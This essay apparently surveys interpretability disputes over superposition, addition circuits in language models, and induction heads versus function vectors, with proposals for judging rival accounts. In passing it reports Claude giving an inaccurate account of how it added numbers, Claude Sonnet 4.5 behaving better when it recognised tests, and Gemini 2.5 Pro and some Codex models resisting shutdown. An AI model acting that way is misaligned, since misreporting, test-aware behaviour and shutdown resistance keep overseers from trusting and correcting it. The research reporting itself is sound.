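Some evidence for superposition doesn't depend on SAEs. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) links superposition to the drop in error as language models get larger. In its toy model, strong superposition makes error inversely proportional to width, and the paper reports that measurements on open language models fit this pattern. However, those measurements treat each token as a feature and cover only the final matrix that produces the logits. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens and 768 dimensions, so the tokens' directions in that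 matrix have to overlap. This overlap doesn't show whether features are also in superposition in the middle layers, which the dispute about neurons concerns.

Researchers can also train networks that have less room to mix features. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models trained with most weights fixed at zero. Their circuits for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict text equally well. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that many single weights in such models have an interpretable role, far more than in an ordinary model. Both superposition and rotation would explain these results. A rotated feature needs connections to many neurons, which a network with few connections can't provide.

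A more direct test would start with features that researchers name in advance. Shi and colleagues count features as superposed only if their directions overlap and a single decoder can recover each one accurately. If researchers showed this for more features than a middle layer has dimensions, they would establish that the layer stores those features in superposition. Interventions could then test whether the model uses them.

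Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for neurons and transcoder features that respond to 1,500 particular two-word phrases. The best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the best neuron almost never did. They are unsure whether the model represents these phrases as features or the transcoder learned them because common phrases help it reconstruct text.

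## Disputed circuits in language models: addition and in-context learning

Three groups have studied how language models add whole numbers, and each described a different method. One looked at single neurons, another at curves in activation space and the third at learned features. Researchers can check a model's answer to every two-digit sum, since there are only 10,000. But models also add numbers in dates, tables and citations, and there are too many of those to test them all.

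### Three accounts of addition

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) describes a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each detect a simple pattern in the numbers and make matching answers more likely. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) argues that models place numbers on a helix and add them by rotation, as in the Clock account of modular addition. Lindsey and colleagues describe parallel paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where one path estimates the rough size of the answer and the other computes its exact last digit.

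| Account | Models | Numbers added | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristics | Mainly Llama 3 8B; also Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J | 0 to 300 | Single neurons |
| Helix | Mainly GPT-J; also Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3.1 8B | 0 to 99 | Directions in the residual stream, then heads, layers and neurons |
| Parallel paths | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 to 99 | Features of a cross-layer transcoder |

Even when two groups studied the same model, GPT-J, they were largely explaining how it did different sums. It got 80.5% of additions right in Kantamneni and Tegmark's tests but only 23% in those of Nikankin and colleagues, who used larger numbers and gave no instructions. Only about 11% of the pairs in their larger range have both numbers below 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark also found a sharp break in GPT-J's representations at 100, so the model may handle three-digit numbers differently.

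The first two accounts agree that a few attention heads copy the numbers to the last token, where feed-forward layers produce the answer. In Llama 3 8B, a circuit with just six heads and the feed-forward layers has a faithfulness of 0.97 for addition, but that score doesn't show what the layers compute.

### The sum 36 + 59

On the heuristics account, the model answers 95 because that number fits more rules than any other. Suppose one neuron adds 1 to the logits of all answers from 90 to 100, and another adds 1 to the logits of all answers ending in 5. Then the logit for 95 rises by 2 and every other logit rises by at most 1. Other neurons respond to only one of the inputs, for example by activating when the first number is below 50, and later layers use this information.

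The helix account describes the vector for a number $a$ as

$$\text{helix}(a) = C\,\big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \dots\big]^\top, \qquad T = 2,\,5,\,10,\,100$$

where $C$ is a fitted matrix. This gives a line and four circles. On the circle with period 10, 36 sits at 216° and 59 at 324°. The angles add up to 540°, which is the same direction as 180°, where the numbers that end in 5 sit. On the circle with period 100, the angles are 129.6° and 212.4°, and their total of 342° is the position of 95. It is also the position of 195, so the model needs the line to tell these two apart.

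Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two paths. One combines "about 36" and "about 60" into "about 92". The other has a lookup feature for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, which leads to "ends in 5". Together they give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. They traced how Claude had computed the answer in that conversation and found the same features as before, so its description was wrong.

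### The evidence for each account

Nikankin and colleagues picked the 200 most influential neurons in each of 16 layers of Llama 3 8B and matched 91% of them to at least one rule. A neuron matched a rule if the prompts that activated it most overlapped by at least 60% with the prompts that fitted the rule. There were many possible rules, including 83 based on remainders for each input and for the answer, so the 91% is hard to interpret without knowing how many unimportant neurons would also match.

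The ablations are better evidence. Zeroing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy by an average of 29 points, from 95%, on prompts that fitted the rule, and usually did less damage on other prompts. Removing the neurons whose rules fitted a given sum also did much more damage than removing the same number of neurons whose rules didn't fit.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by patching. They ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced that number's vector with the helix's approximation of the vector for the right number. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the right answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real vector. Patching with the nine main directions in the data, found by principal component analysis, raised it by 6.13, and patching with a polynomial raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no effect, so the formula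 isn't so flexible that it can fit any data.

This is strong evidence about how GPT-J represents numbers, but the rotation is mostly inferred. Kantamneni and Tegmark found vectors that fit $\text{helix}(a+b)$ at the last token, but they could not isolate the step that produces them. They mention the Pizza algorithm as another possibility. With that algorithm, the strength of the period-10 signal would be proportional to $|\cos(\pi(a-b)/10)|$. The signal would be at full strength for 36 + 56, at 59% for 36 + 59 and at zero for 36 + 51, whereas a Clock would give the same strength for all three. They did not report this comparison.

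The helix is a much shorter description than a list of 3,200 neurons and their rules, but it leaves out the hardest step. The two accounts may describe some of the same neurons. A neuron that responds to answers ending in 5 repeats its pattern every 10 numbers, so waves can describe it. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted such waves to about 4,600 of GPT-J's neurons, 1% of the total, and the fitted versions did about 75% as well as the real ones. Waves fit some neurons less easily. In Llama 3 8B, Nikankin and colleagues found a neuron that responds to subtraction answers divisible by 8, a pattern that matches none of the helix's periods.

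### Errors and interventions that could separate them

GPT-J's mistakes look like a promising test. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. The helix account explains this pattern well. Suppose the model scores each answer by adding one cosine for each of the four circles, with equal weights. Then for 36 + 59, the right answer, 95, gets 4.00, while 85 and 105 get 3.81 and 94 gets 1.12.

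The other two accounts predict the same mistakes, because if the last digit is exact and the size is only approximate, an error in the size will usually move the answer by 10. However, the mistakes are evidence against the schoolbook method. If GPT-J were failing to carry, answers that are 10 too low should be especially common when the last digits add up to 10 or more, but Kantamneni and Tegmark found no significant difference.

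Errors of 100 would better distinguish the two accounts. On the helix account, removing the line and keeping the circles should make the model confuse 95 with 195, because all four periods divide 100. On the parallel-paths account, damaging the model's estimate of size should shift its answer to 85 or 105 long before it reached 195.

Another test is to remove whatever corresponds to the 6 + 9 lookup and compare the effects on 46 + 29 and 37 + 58. On the parallel-paths account, the model should get the last digit of 46 + 29 wrong, but 37 + 58 should be unaffected even though it has the same answer as 36 + 59. A neuron that responds only to the answer would respond identically to 36 + 59 and 37 + 58, and a helix for $a+b$ would also be the same for both. The test has to target the step before the sum appears, because Claude also has features for "the sum ends in 5", which 46 + 29 and 37 + 58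 would both use.

Lindsey and colleagues came close to this test with an academic citation. Claude had to predict the year volume 36 of a journal appeared, which meant adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. The same 6 + 9 feature was active, and replacing it with the feature for 9 + 9 changed the prediction from 1995 to 1998. The last digit changed as the account predicts, but the experiment didn't include a sum with the same answer and different digits. Lindsey and colleagues also say that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

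### A shared adder in Llama

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative interventions so far, using questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Llama 3.1 8B answers this question by computing 6 + 8 = 14 and then converting 14 to February. The model represents the months on a circle, but it does not find the answer by rotating six steps around it.

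They showed this by copying activations from the question about August into an ordinary addition prompt, which made the model answer 14. Across all the month questions, such swaps produced the predicted sum more than 60% of the time and never produced a month. Sometimes the answer was 100 too high, for example 114. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't represent the hundreds digit in these questions because the sums are always small. The circles alone would also produce this error, since their periods (2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100) all divide 100.

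They also narrowed down the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate. Just before the feed-forward layer in layer 18, they could swap either input at the last token with an IIA above 95%. Just after it, the IIA for the month fell by about 80 points, while the IIA for the answer reached 100%. They identified 28 neurons in that feed-forward layer, about 0.2% of the total, that form separate groups, each of which computes the sum for one period.

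Each neuron responds to a pattern in the numbers, and neurons with the same period together produce a position on one circle. The heuristics and helix accounts therefore appear to describe one mechanism at different levels, since an unordered set of rules would not need to be organised this way. Models may still differ in how they combine the two numbers. Llama 3.1's feed-forward layers multiply pairs of values, so they could in principle compute the products that the Clock requires. GPT-J's layers have no such multiplication, yet Kantamneni and Tegmark found a weaker fit to $\text{helix}(a+b)$ in Llama than in GPT-J.

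Feucht and colleagues had to make the signal ten times stronger than normal to steer the answers using directions learned from addition, so the model may use more than these directions. The model also represents the months on a circle, but this circle plays no part in the addition, so finding numbers on a circle isn't enough to show that a model rotates them.

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes Claude's two addition paths as complementary parts of one computation, not distinct circuits. That seems right, because neither "about 92" nor "ends in 5" is enough on its own to give 95. It is still unclear whether the lookup features also correspond to groups of periodic neurons. Ablation has shown which parts of these models do the adding, but interventions that test a predicted answer have revealed more about how those parts add.

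### Induction heads and function vectors

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt. Given "hot: cold, big: small, tall:", a language model usually continues with "short" without being told to give opposites.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) attributes in-context learning mainly to induction heads. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and makes the model more likely to predict that token next. If "Harry Potter" appears early in a text, the head makes "Potter" more likely after the next "Harry". Part of the argument is by elimination. In a model with only attention layers, the direct path from the current token to the output carries nothing from earlier in the text, so in-context learning must come from the attention heads. In two-layer models, the only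 other serious candidates were heads that simply copy earlier tokens.

The rival account comes from Todd and colleagues and, separately, Hendel and colleagues, who found that certain heads produce a function vector, a compact representation of the task. Adding the vector for "give the opposite" to a run without useful examples can make the model do the task.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two accounts in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave each head two scores:

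- For the **induction score**, they showed the model 50 random tokens and then the same 50 again. The score is the average share of a head's attention, at each repeated token, that goes to the token that came next the first time.
- For the **function-vector score**, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples so that the examples became useless. They then replaced the head's output with its average on good prompts for the task and measured how much the model's score for the right answer $y$ rose:

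$$S_{FV} = f(\tilde p \mid a := \bar a^{\,t})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

Here $\tilde p$ is the shuffled prompt, $a$ is the head's output and $\bar a^{\,t}$ is its average for task $t$.

In seven of the models, no head was in the top 2% on both scores. In the others, the overlap was 5–15%. These sets are small (a single head in the smallest model), so the lack of overlap is weak evidence by itself. The two scores are also related. In most models, the top function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the top induction heads ranked about as high for function vectors.

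### What the ablations showed

Yin and Steinhardt replaced the outputs of 1–20% of the heads with their averages and measured accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. Removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy more than removing induction heads, and the gap was wider in larger models. Removing induction heads still lowered accuracy more than removing random heads, which is consistent with earlier studies that attributed in-context learning to induction heads.

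Controlling for heads that do both jobs changed the result. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads while sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads did about as little damage as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still did a lot of damage. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally, so a conclusion drawn from small models would not have held for larger ones.

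The comparison somewhat favours function vectors, because Yin and Steinhardt chose the function-vector heads for their effect on the model's answers and the induction heads only for where they attend. They used separate tasks for choosing and testing the heads, which rules out the simplest form of circularity. The control is also imperfect, since many of the function-vector heads they removed probably had fairly high induction scores too. But removing the strongest induction heads did little in large models, so the weaker induction in the function-vector heads is unlikely to explain the damage from removing them, unless other heads compensate when the strongest induction heads are removed.

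Much of the disagreement with Olsson and colleagues comes from the metric they used for in-context learning, which is how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On this measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, though the difference shrank as models grew. In the smallest models, removing either kind had little more effect than removing random heads.

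The older metric can also rise when a model gets worse. Suppose the loss, a measure of prediction error, is 3.0 at token 50 and 2.6 at token 500, a difference of 0.4. If an ablation raises the losses to 3.5 and 2.9, the difference grows to 0.6 and in-context learning appears to improve. Olsson and colleagues noticed this when ablating most other heads appeared to increase in-context learning. They explained that the context can make up for some of the damage to ordinary prediction.

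So ablation helped to resolve this dispute, but only after Yin and Steinhardt separated the overlapping heads and measured accuracy on the tasks themselves. Their results favour function vectors as the explanation of how models learn a task from examples, and leave induction heads a role in predicting long texts. Induction heads probably also copy tokens, which fits Makou and colleagues' 2026 finding that Pythia models copy rare and common tokens by a shared mechanism. But copying is not enough for a task such as finding opposites, because the answer may not appear in the prompt.

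### Predictions still to test

Yin and Steinhardt also followed seven Pythia models through training. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads started with high induction scores that later fell, while no head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction is a stepping stone to function vectors. Alternatively, these heads might implement both mechanisms, with their induction scores falling as their attention becomes more varied. Yin and Steinhardt think this is less likely because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still greatly impairs performance.

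Accuracy on the tasks began to rise at about the time induction heads appeared, long before function-vector heads were strong. If induction heads caused that early rise, removing them from a model at step 5,000 should hurt accuracy much more than removing them from the fully trained model. Yin and Steinhardt propose removing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still develop.

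The two accounts also predict different answers when an example breaks the pattern. In the prompt "hot: cold, tall: tiny, big: small, fast: slow, tall:", an induction head that matches "tall:" would promote "tiny", which followed it earlier, while a function vector for opposites would promote "short". Removing the induction heads should therefore push the answer towards "short", and removing the function-vector heads should push it towards "tiny". Yin and Steinhardt's tasks were not designed to create such conflicts, so their ablations measure how much each kind of head matters but not which answer it promotes.

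## Weighing the criteria when they disagree

The criteria don't always favour the same account. In the indirect-object task, the circuit without backup or negative heads is both smaller and more faithful than Wang and colleagues' full circuit, but it responds quite differently from the model when researchers knock out a few heads. Anyone who still prefers the full circuit is putting the prediction of interventions ahead of size and faithfulness, which is a defensible choice but not the only one.

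### Putting causal prediction first

Williams and colleagues say a key virtue of mechanistic explanations in any science is that they support intervention, because knowing which parts produce a phenomenon shows how to change it. A summary of past behaviour can fit perfectly without showing what would happen if someone altered a part.

Gao (2025) argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that knowing why a safety method works, rather than only that it works, gives researchers some idea which changes in future models would break it. Gao therefore wants researchers to measure progress with increasingly strict causal tests. In one such test, researchers replace a feature's activations with activations simulated from a written explanation of the feature, then check whether the model performs as well as before. They could use this test to compare two rival descriptions of the same feature.

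The trouble is that the strictest tests don't rank anything yet. Gao concedes that the strongest available metrics give every existing technique a score of zero, and a test that every account fails can't choose between two of them. Researchers have to use weaker tests, which wrong accounts can pass, as when non-linear maps reached an IIA of 100% on untrained models. Gao's answer is to tighten the weaker tests gradually. For example, the circuits in weight-sparse transformers survived when researchers replaced everything else with averages over all the training text, which is a harder test than averaging over the task's prompts. (The researchers had trained those models to be easy to interpret, so the comparison with GPT-2 is loose.)

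Even with perfect tests, there would be a second problem with judging accounts only by how well they predict the results of interventions. A complete record of the network's weights and activations predicts every result correctly, so no account could score higher.

### Simplicity and unification as evidence of truth

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, use that printout as an example of a valid but bad explanation, because it compresses nothing and treats every input separately. They propose judging explanations by explanatory virtues, properties they consider signs of truth, which they collect from four traditions in the philosophy of science.

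One of these virtues is co-explanation, which measures how much better an account $E$ predicts several observations together than one at a time:

$$\text{CoEx}(E) = \log \frac{P(x_1, \dots, x_n \mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_i \mid E)}$$

In addition modulo 59, a circle can have 29 distinct frequencies. Suppose that on one account a neuron's input and output weights always share a frequency, and on a rival account their frequencies are unrelated. Neither account predicts which frequencies will appear. A researcher then finds frequency 15 in both the input and output weights. Each observation alone had a probability of 1/29 under both accounts, but the pair had a probability of 1/29 under the shared-frequency account and 1/841 under the rival. The shared-frequency account's co-explanation is therefore $\log_2 29$, or about 4.9 bits, and the rival's is zero. Unification is the expected value of an account's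 co-explanation before the data are seen.

Another virtue, which comes from the physicist David Deutsch, is being hard to vary. Formally, an account is hard to vary if it is at a local maximum of

$$hv(E) = \log P(\text{data} \mid E) - k(E)$$

where $k$ is the account's complexity. If both terms are in bits, this is just description length with the sign reversed, so an account is hard to vary when no small edit would shorten the total. Two incompatible accounts can both meet this condition, each being the best in its own neighbourhood, and researchers would still have to compare their totals.

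Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider the most important virtues for choosing between accounts to be simplicity, being hard to vary, and fruitfulness. Fruitfulness is the probability an account assigns to observations that weren't available when it was proposed.

In "Evaluating Explanations", Ayonrinde and Jaburi grade interpretability methods, not individual accounts, using a rubric with up to three grades per virtue. Circuit analysis does well on accuracy and testability but badly on unification, since researchers mostly study one circuit at a time and have few general laws about which circuits to expect. Sparse autoencoders get some credit for explaining many activations with one dictionary, but their explanations may be easy to vary, because some features barely affect the model's output and researchers can enlarge the dictionary without a clear reason. Grouping inputs into clusters is testable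 but gives no causal chain. Compact proofs do well on many of the virtues, since they reward accuracy and simplicity directly. The grades are the researchers' own judgements, and Jaburi has also worked on compact proofs.

The framework can rank accounts very differently from faithfulness alone. On the indirect-object task, the full printout would rank first by faithfulness at 100%, followed by the circuit without backup heads at about 97% and Wang and colleagues' circuit at 87%. Under the framework's virtues, the printout would fall to the bottom or near it, but the two circuits would have no clear order. The circuit without backup heads is simpler and more accurate on the original prompts, while Wang and colleagues' larger circuit does better on the knockouts, which count towards fruitfulness. The framework has no fixed weights for trading one virtue against another.

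Researchers could measure simplicity by the number of parts an account mentions, the bits needed to state it, or the length of the shortest program that generates it. These measures can rank the same accounts differently, so someone could pick whichever one favours their own account. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that defining simplicity is an open problem, but reply that virtues such as simplicity apply when all else is equal, and that accounts can be compared on accuracy and simplicity together. It is sensible to reject an account that is worse than a rival on both, but this leaves many disputes undecided.

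Unification can also mislead when used on its own. Conspiracy theories connect many odd facts, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi use them to show what goes wrong when people undervalue simplicity. Whether simpler accounts of trained networks are more likely to be true is partly an empirical question. Researchers could test this on transformers compiled from known programs by checking how often the true account is simpler than its rivals.

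### Letting the purpose decide

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's interpretability team had stopped aiming for complete reverse-engineering. The team now judges its work by proxy tasks, measurable tasks that stand in for a safety problem with future models. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and reduced their reconstruction error, but couldn't tell from that error how useful they were. It learned more by testing predictions. For example, it tested the prediction that classifiers built on a few SAE features would cope better with new kinds of data, which turned out to be mostly false.

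The team's main example is an audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a vector associated with that recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The team takes this as evidence that a very incomplete account can be enough.

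But the vector might also contain concepts related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it would have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. Google DeepMind thinks this is unlikely but important to rule out. The rise to 8% can't do that, because an intervention can work even if the account behind it is wrong. For example, edits to a model's facts work in layers where tracing doesn't find those facts. Anyone deciding whether to release a model needs to know which explanation is true.

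The pragmatist can reply that a proxy task may itself be a test of understanding. If a single direction in a model controls whether it refuses requests, removing that direction should make it comply. The purpose also shows which accounts are worth separating, and sometimes the test is cheap. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems, which could have been self-preservation or confusion about conflicting instructions. The team read the model's written reasoning and then changed the prompt to give shutdown absolute priority. The model always complied, which favours confusion, and nobody had to look inside it. (Some of OpenAI's Codex models still resisted occasionally with the same instruction, so the answer for Gemini may not carry over.)

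Orgad, Barez and colleagues, in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), defend a broader version of this view. They want researchers to judge findings by the decisions they make possible outside interpretability, and to compare methods with ordinary baselines such as prompting and fine-tuning. They also ask for specificity, which makes comparison with rivals part of being useful. The component a researcher names should explain the behaviour better than alternatives do, and changing it should not affect unrelated behaviour.

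An account's purpose is a good guide to how precise it has to be. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a rough account may be enough for steering a model, while a guarantee about a critical system needs a much more exact one. But a false account is still false even when some of its errors are harmless for the purpose at hand.

### Letting several accounts stand

Pluralists question whether researchers have to choose between accounts. For example, many researchers see feature splitting in larger sparse autoencoders as a problem because they have no principled way to pick the right level of detail. Williams and colleagues reply that it is a problem only if there is one correct list of features. Someone who wants to control a model's outputs and someone who wants to detect deception may need different lists.

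Pluralism could protect any account from refutation, since its defenders can always call it another perspective. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also hold that a trained network contains its own explanation in the structures it has learned, and that an account either matches these or doesn't. Pluralists can accept most of this, since an account that predicts the wrong output still fails at whatever level it describes. Two accounts can therefore both be accepted only if their predictions are compatible. The heuristics and helix accounts of addition may be compatible, but pure Clock and pure Pizza accounts of the computation on the same circle are not.

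Some disputes are about what a word refers to. Williams and colleagues note that researchers use "feature" both for something inside the network, such as a direction, and for the input property it represents. Two researchers can agree on the direction but disagree about what it represents, or the reverse, and they would need different experiments in each case.

### Disclosing the assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers often report a good score as if it established a mechanism. (This is a different paper from the *Position* that defended sparse autoencoders.) Each common score depends on an assumption that it doesn't test:

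| Result | Untested assumption |
|---|---|
| Patching a component changes the output | The effect did not run through a dormant or parallel route |
| Steering with an SAE feature changes behaviour | The dictionary contains the model's own units |
| A learned alignment has a high IIA | The search found the alignment and did not create it |
| Ablating a neuron has no effect | The information is not spread over other neurons |

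One proposed remedy comes from economics, where papers normally state the assumptions under which their data support a causal claim. An interpretability paper should say in its abstract whether its claim is causal and, if so, name the strategy that supports it. It should number and justify its assumptions in the main text. For each core assumption, it should provide a test, an analysis of what happens if the assumption fails, or a description of the finding that would count against it. It should also explain how its conclusions would change if the assumption were false.

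Lin and Liu audited ten well-known papers to show the need for this. None had a section on assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Five used a score as causal support without separating it from the assumptions, and three only partly separated the two. The other two kept them separate, and both were mainly about how such scores fail.

The audit is weaker than these counts suggest. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, and one person coded them. In a follow-up, two people coded 30 papers and again found no dedicated sections, but they saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, where such a section wouldn't appear. Some of the coding is also harsh. Wang and colleagues are coded as having run no test that could have refuted their claim, although they searched for knockouts that would expose their circuit as incomplete and found some.

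The proposal doesn't depend on the audit. A list of assumptions helps someone comparing two accounts because it shows how a rival account could produce the same result. Authors might paste in boilerplate, but Lin and Liu want reviewers to check that the assumptions and tests have substance.

### Shared guidelines for audits

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) opens with the dispute over networks that multiply permutations, in which outsiders had no good way to choose between two peer-reviewed accounts. It proposes a public platform for replications, negative results and criticisms too small for a paper. Users would debate guidelines there and revise them as evidence came in. The platform would also record which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on, and warn people who follow a claim when one of these fails.

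Lan and colleagues' draft guidelines include testing on held-out and counterfactual inputs, using random samples instead of chosen examples, trying several kinds of prompt when patching, and running each method on random models or scrambled labels. Some object that standards would stifle a young field, and the team replies that the guidelines should be minimal, open to revision and never treated as proof that a study is right. Participation is a harder problem, because the platform needs many active users and the team had not yet recruited any.

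General guidelines would also miss some mistakes. In the permutation dispute, a network with random weights would have been a useless control for the coset interventions, because it can't do the task and so has no accuracy to lose. Using networks that add modulo 53 as a control revealed the tests' weakness, and finding a control like that requires thinking about the particular account.

### An order of work

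These proposals can be combined into a procedure for choosing between two rival accounts. The procedure puts predictions before description length because description length depends on the choice of coding language, while the result of a swap doesn't.

Suppose two researchers disagree about how an attention head helps a language model complete "The capital of France is". In the country account, the head passes on "France" and later layers look up the capital. In the capital account, the head passes on "Paris" itself.

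1. Fix the behaviour and the inputs. The purpose decides these, along with how precise the answer has to be. Set aside some countries and some wordings for later tests. If the model can't answer the prompts, drop both accounts, because there is no behaviour to explain.

2. State both accounts. Each should name the head, the token position, what the head carries and what later layers do with it, as well as any assumptions about the intervention. Drop an account if its defenders can't name a result that would count against it. If the two accounts never make conflicting predictions, keep both and stop.

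3. Register a prediction on which they differ. Save the head's output on "The capital of France is" and paste it into a run on "The currency of Japan is". The country account predicts "euro", the capital account predicts "Paris", and if the head does nothing the answer stays "yen". Before running the test, write down the number of swaps and the share that would count as success. If 150 of 200 swaps give the country account's answer and five give the other's, drop the capital account. If both answers are common, drop the claim that the head does only one job. If almost nothing changes, other heads may carry the same information, so swap them together, and drop both accounts if the answers still don't move.

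4. Vary the ablation. Replace the head's output with zero, with an average and with values from other prompts, and ablate individual connections if an account names them. An average over many countries removes any information about a particular one. If only zeroing does damage, and no backup heads are making up for the loss, drop any account on which the model needs this head to identify the country.

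5. Add random and rival controls. Run the same tests on randomly chosen heads and, where possible, on a model that does the task but for which the account must be false. If the method involves a search, give the rival account the same search and the same number of dimensions. When an account scores just as well on the controls, its score is not evidence for it. Drop the account if it has no other support.

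6. Compare description length. Write the surviving accounts in the same coding language and count the corrections they need on the held-out prompts. Then repeat this with a second language. Drop the longer account only if it is longer both times and predicts nothing that the shorter one gets wrong, including on rare inputs that matter for the purpose.

7. Report a tie as a tie. List the tests that both accounts passed, the assumptions behind them and an experiment that could still separate the two. Don't drop either account for being less elegant. Someone who has to edit the model in the meantime can at least check for side effects that only one account predicts. If removing the head's output ruins the answer about France's capital but leaves its currency and language intact, drop the country account, provided no other head is supplying the country for those questions.
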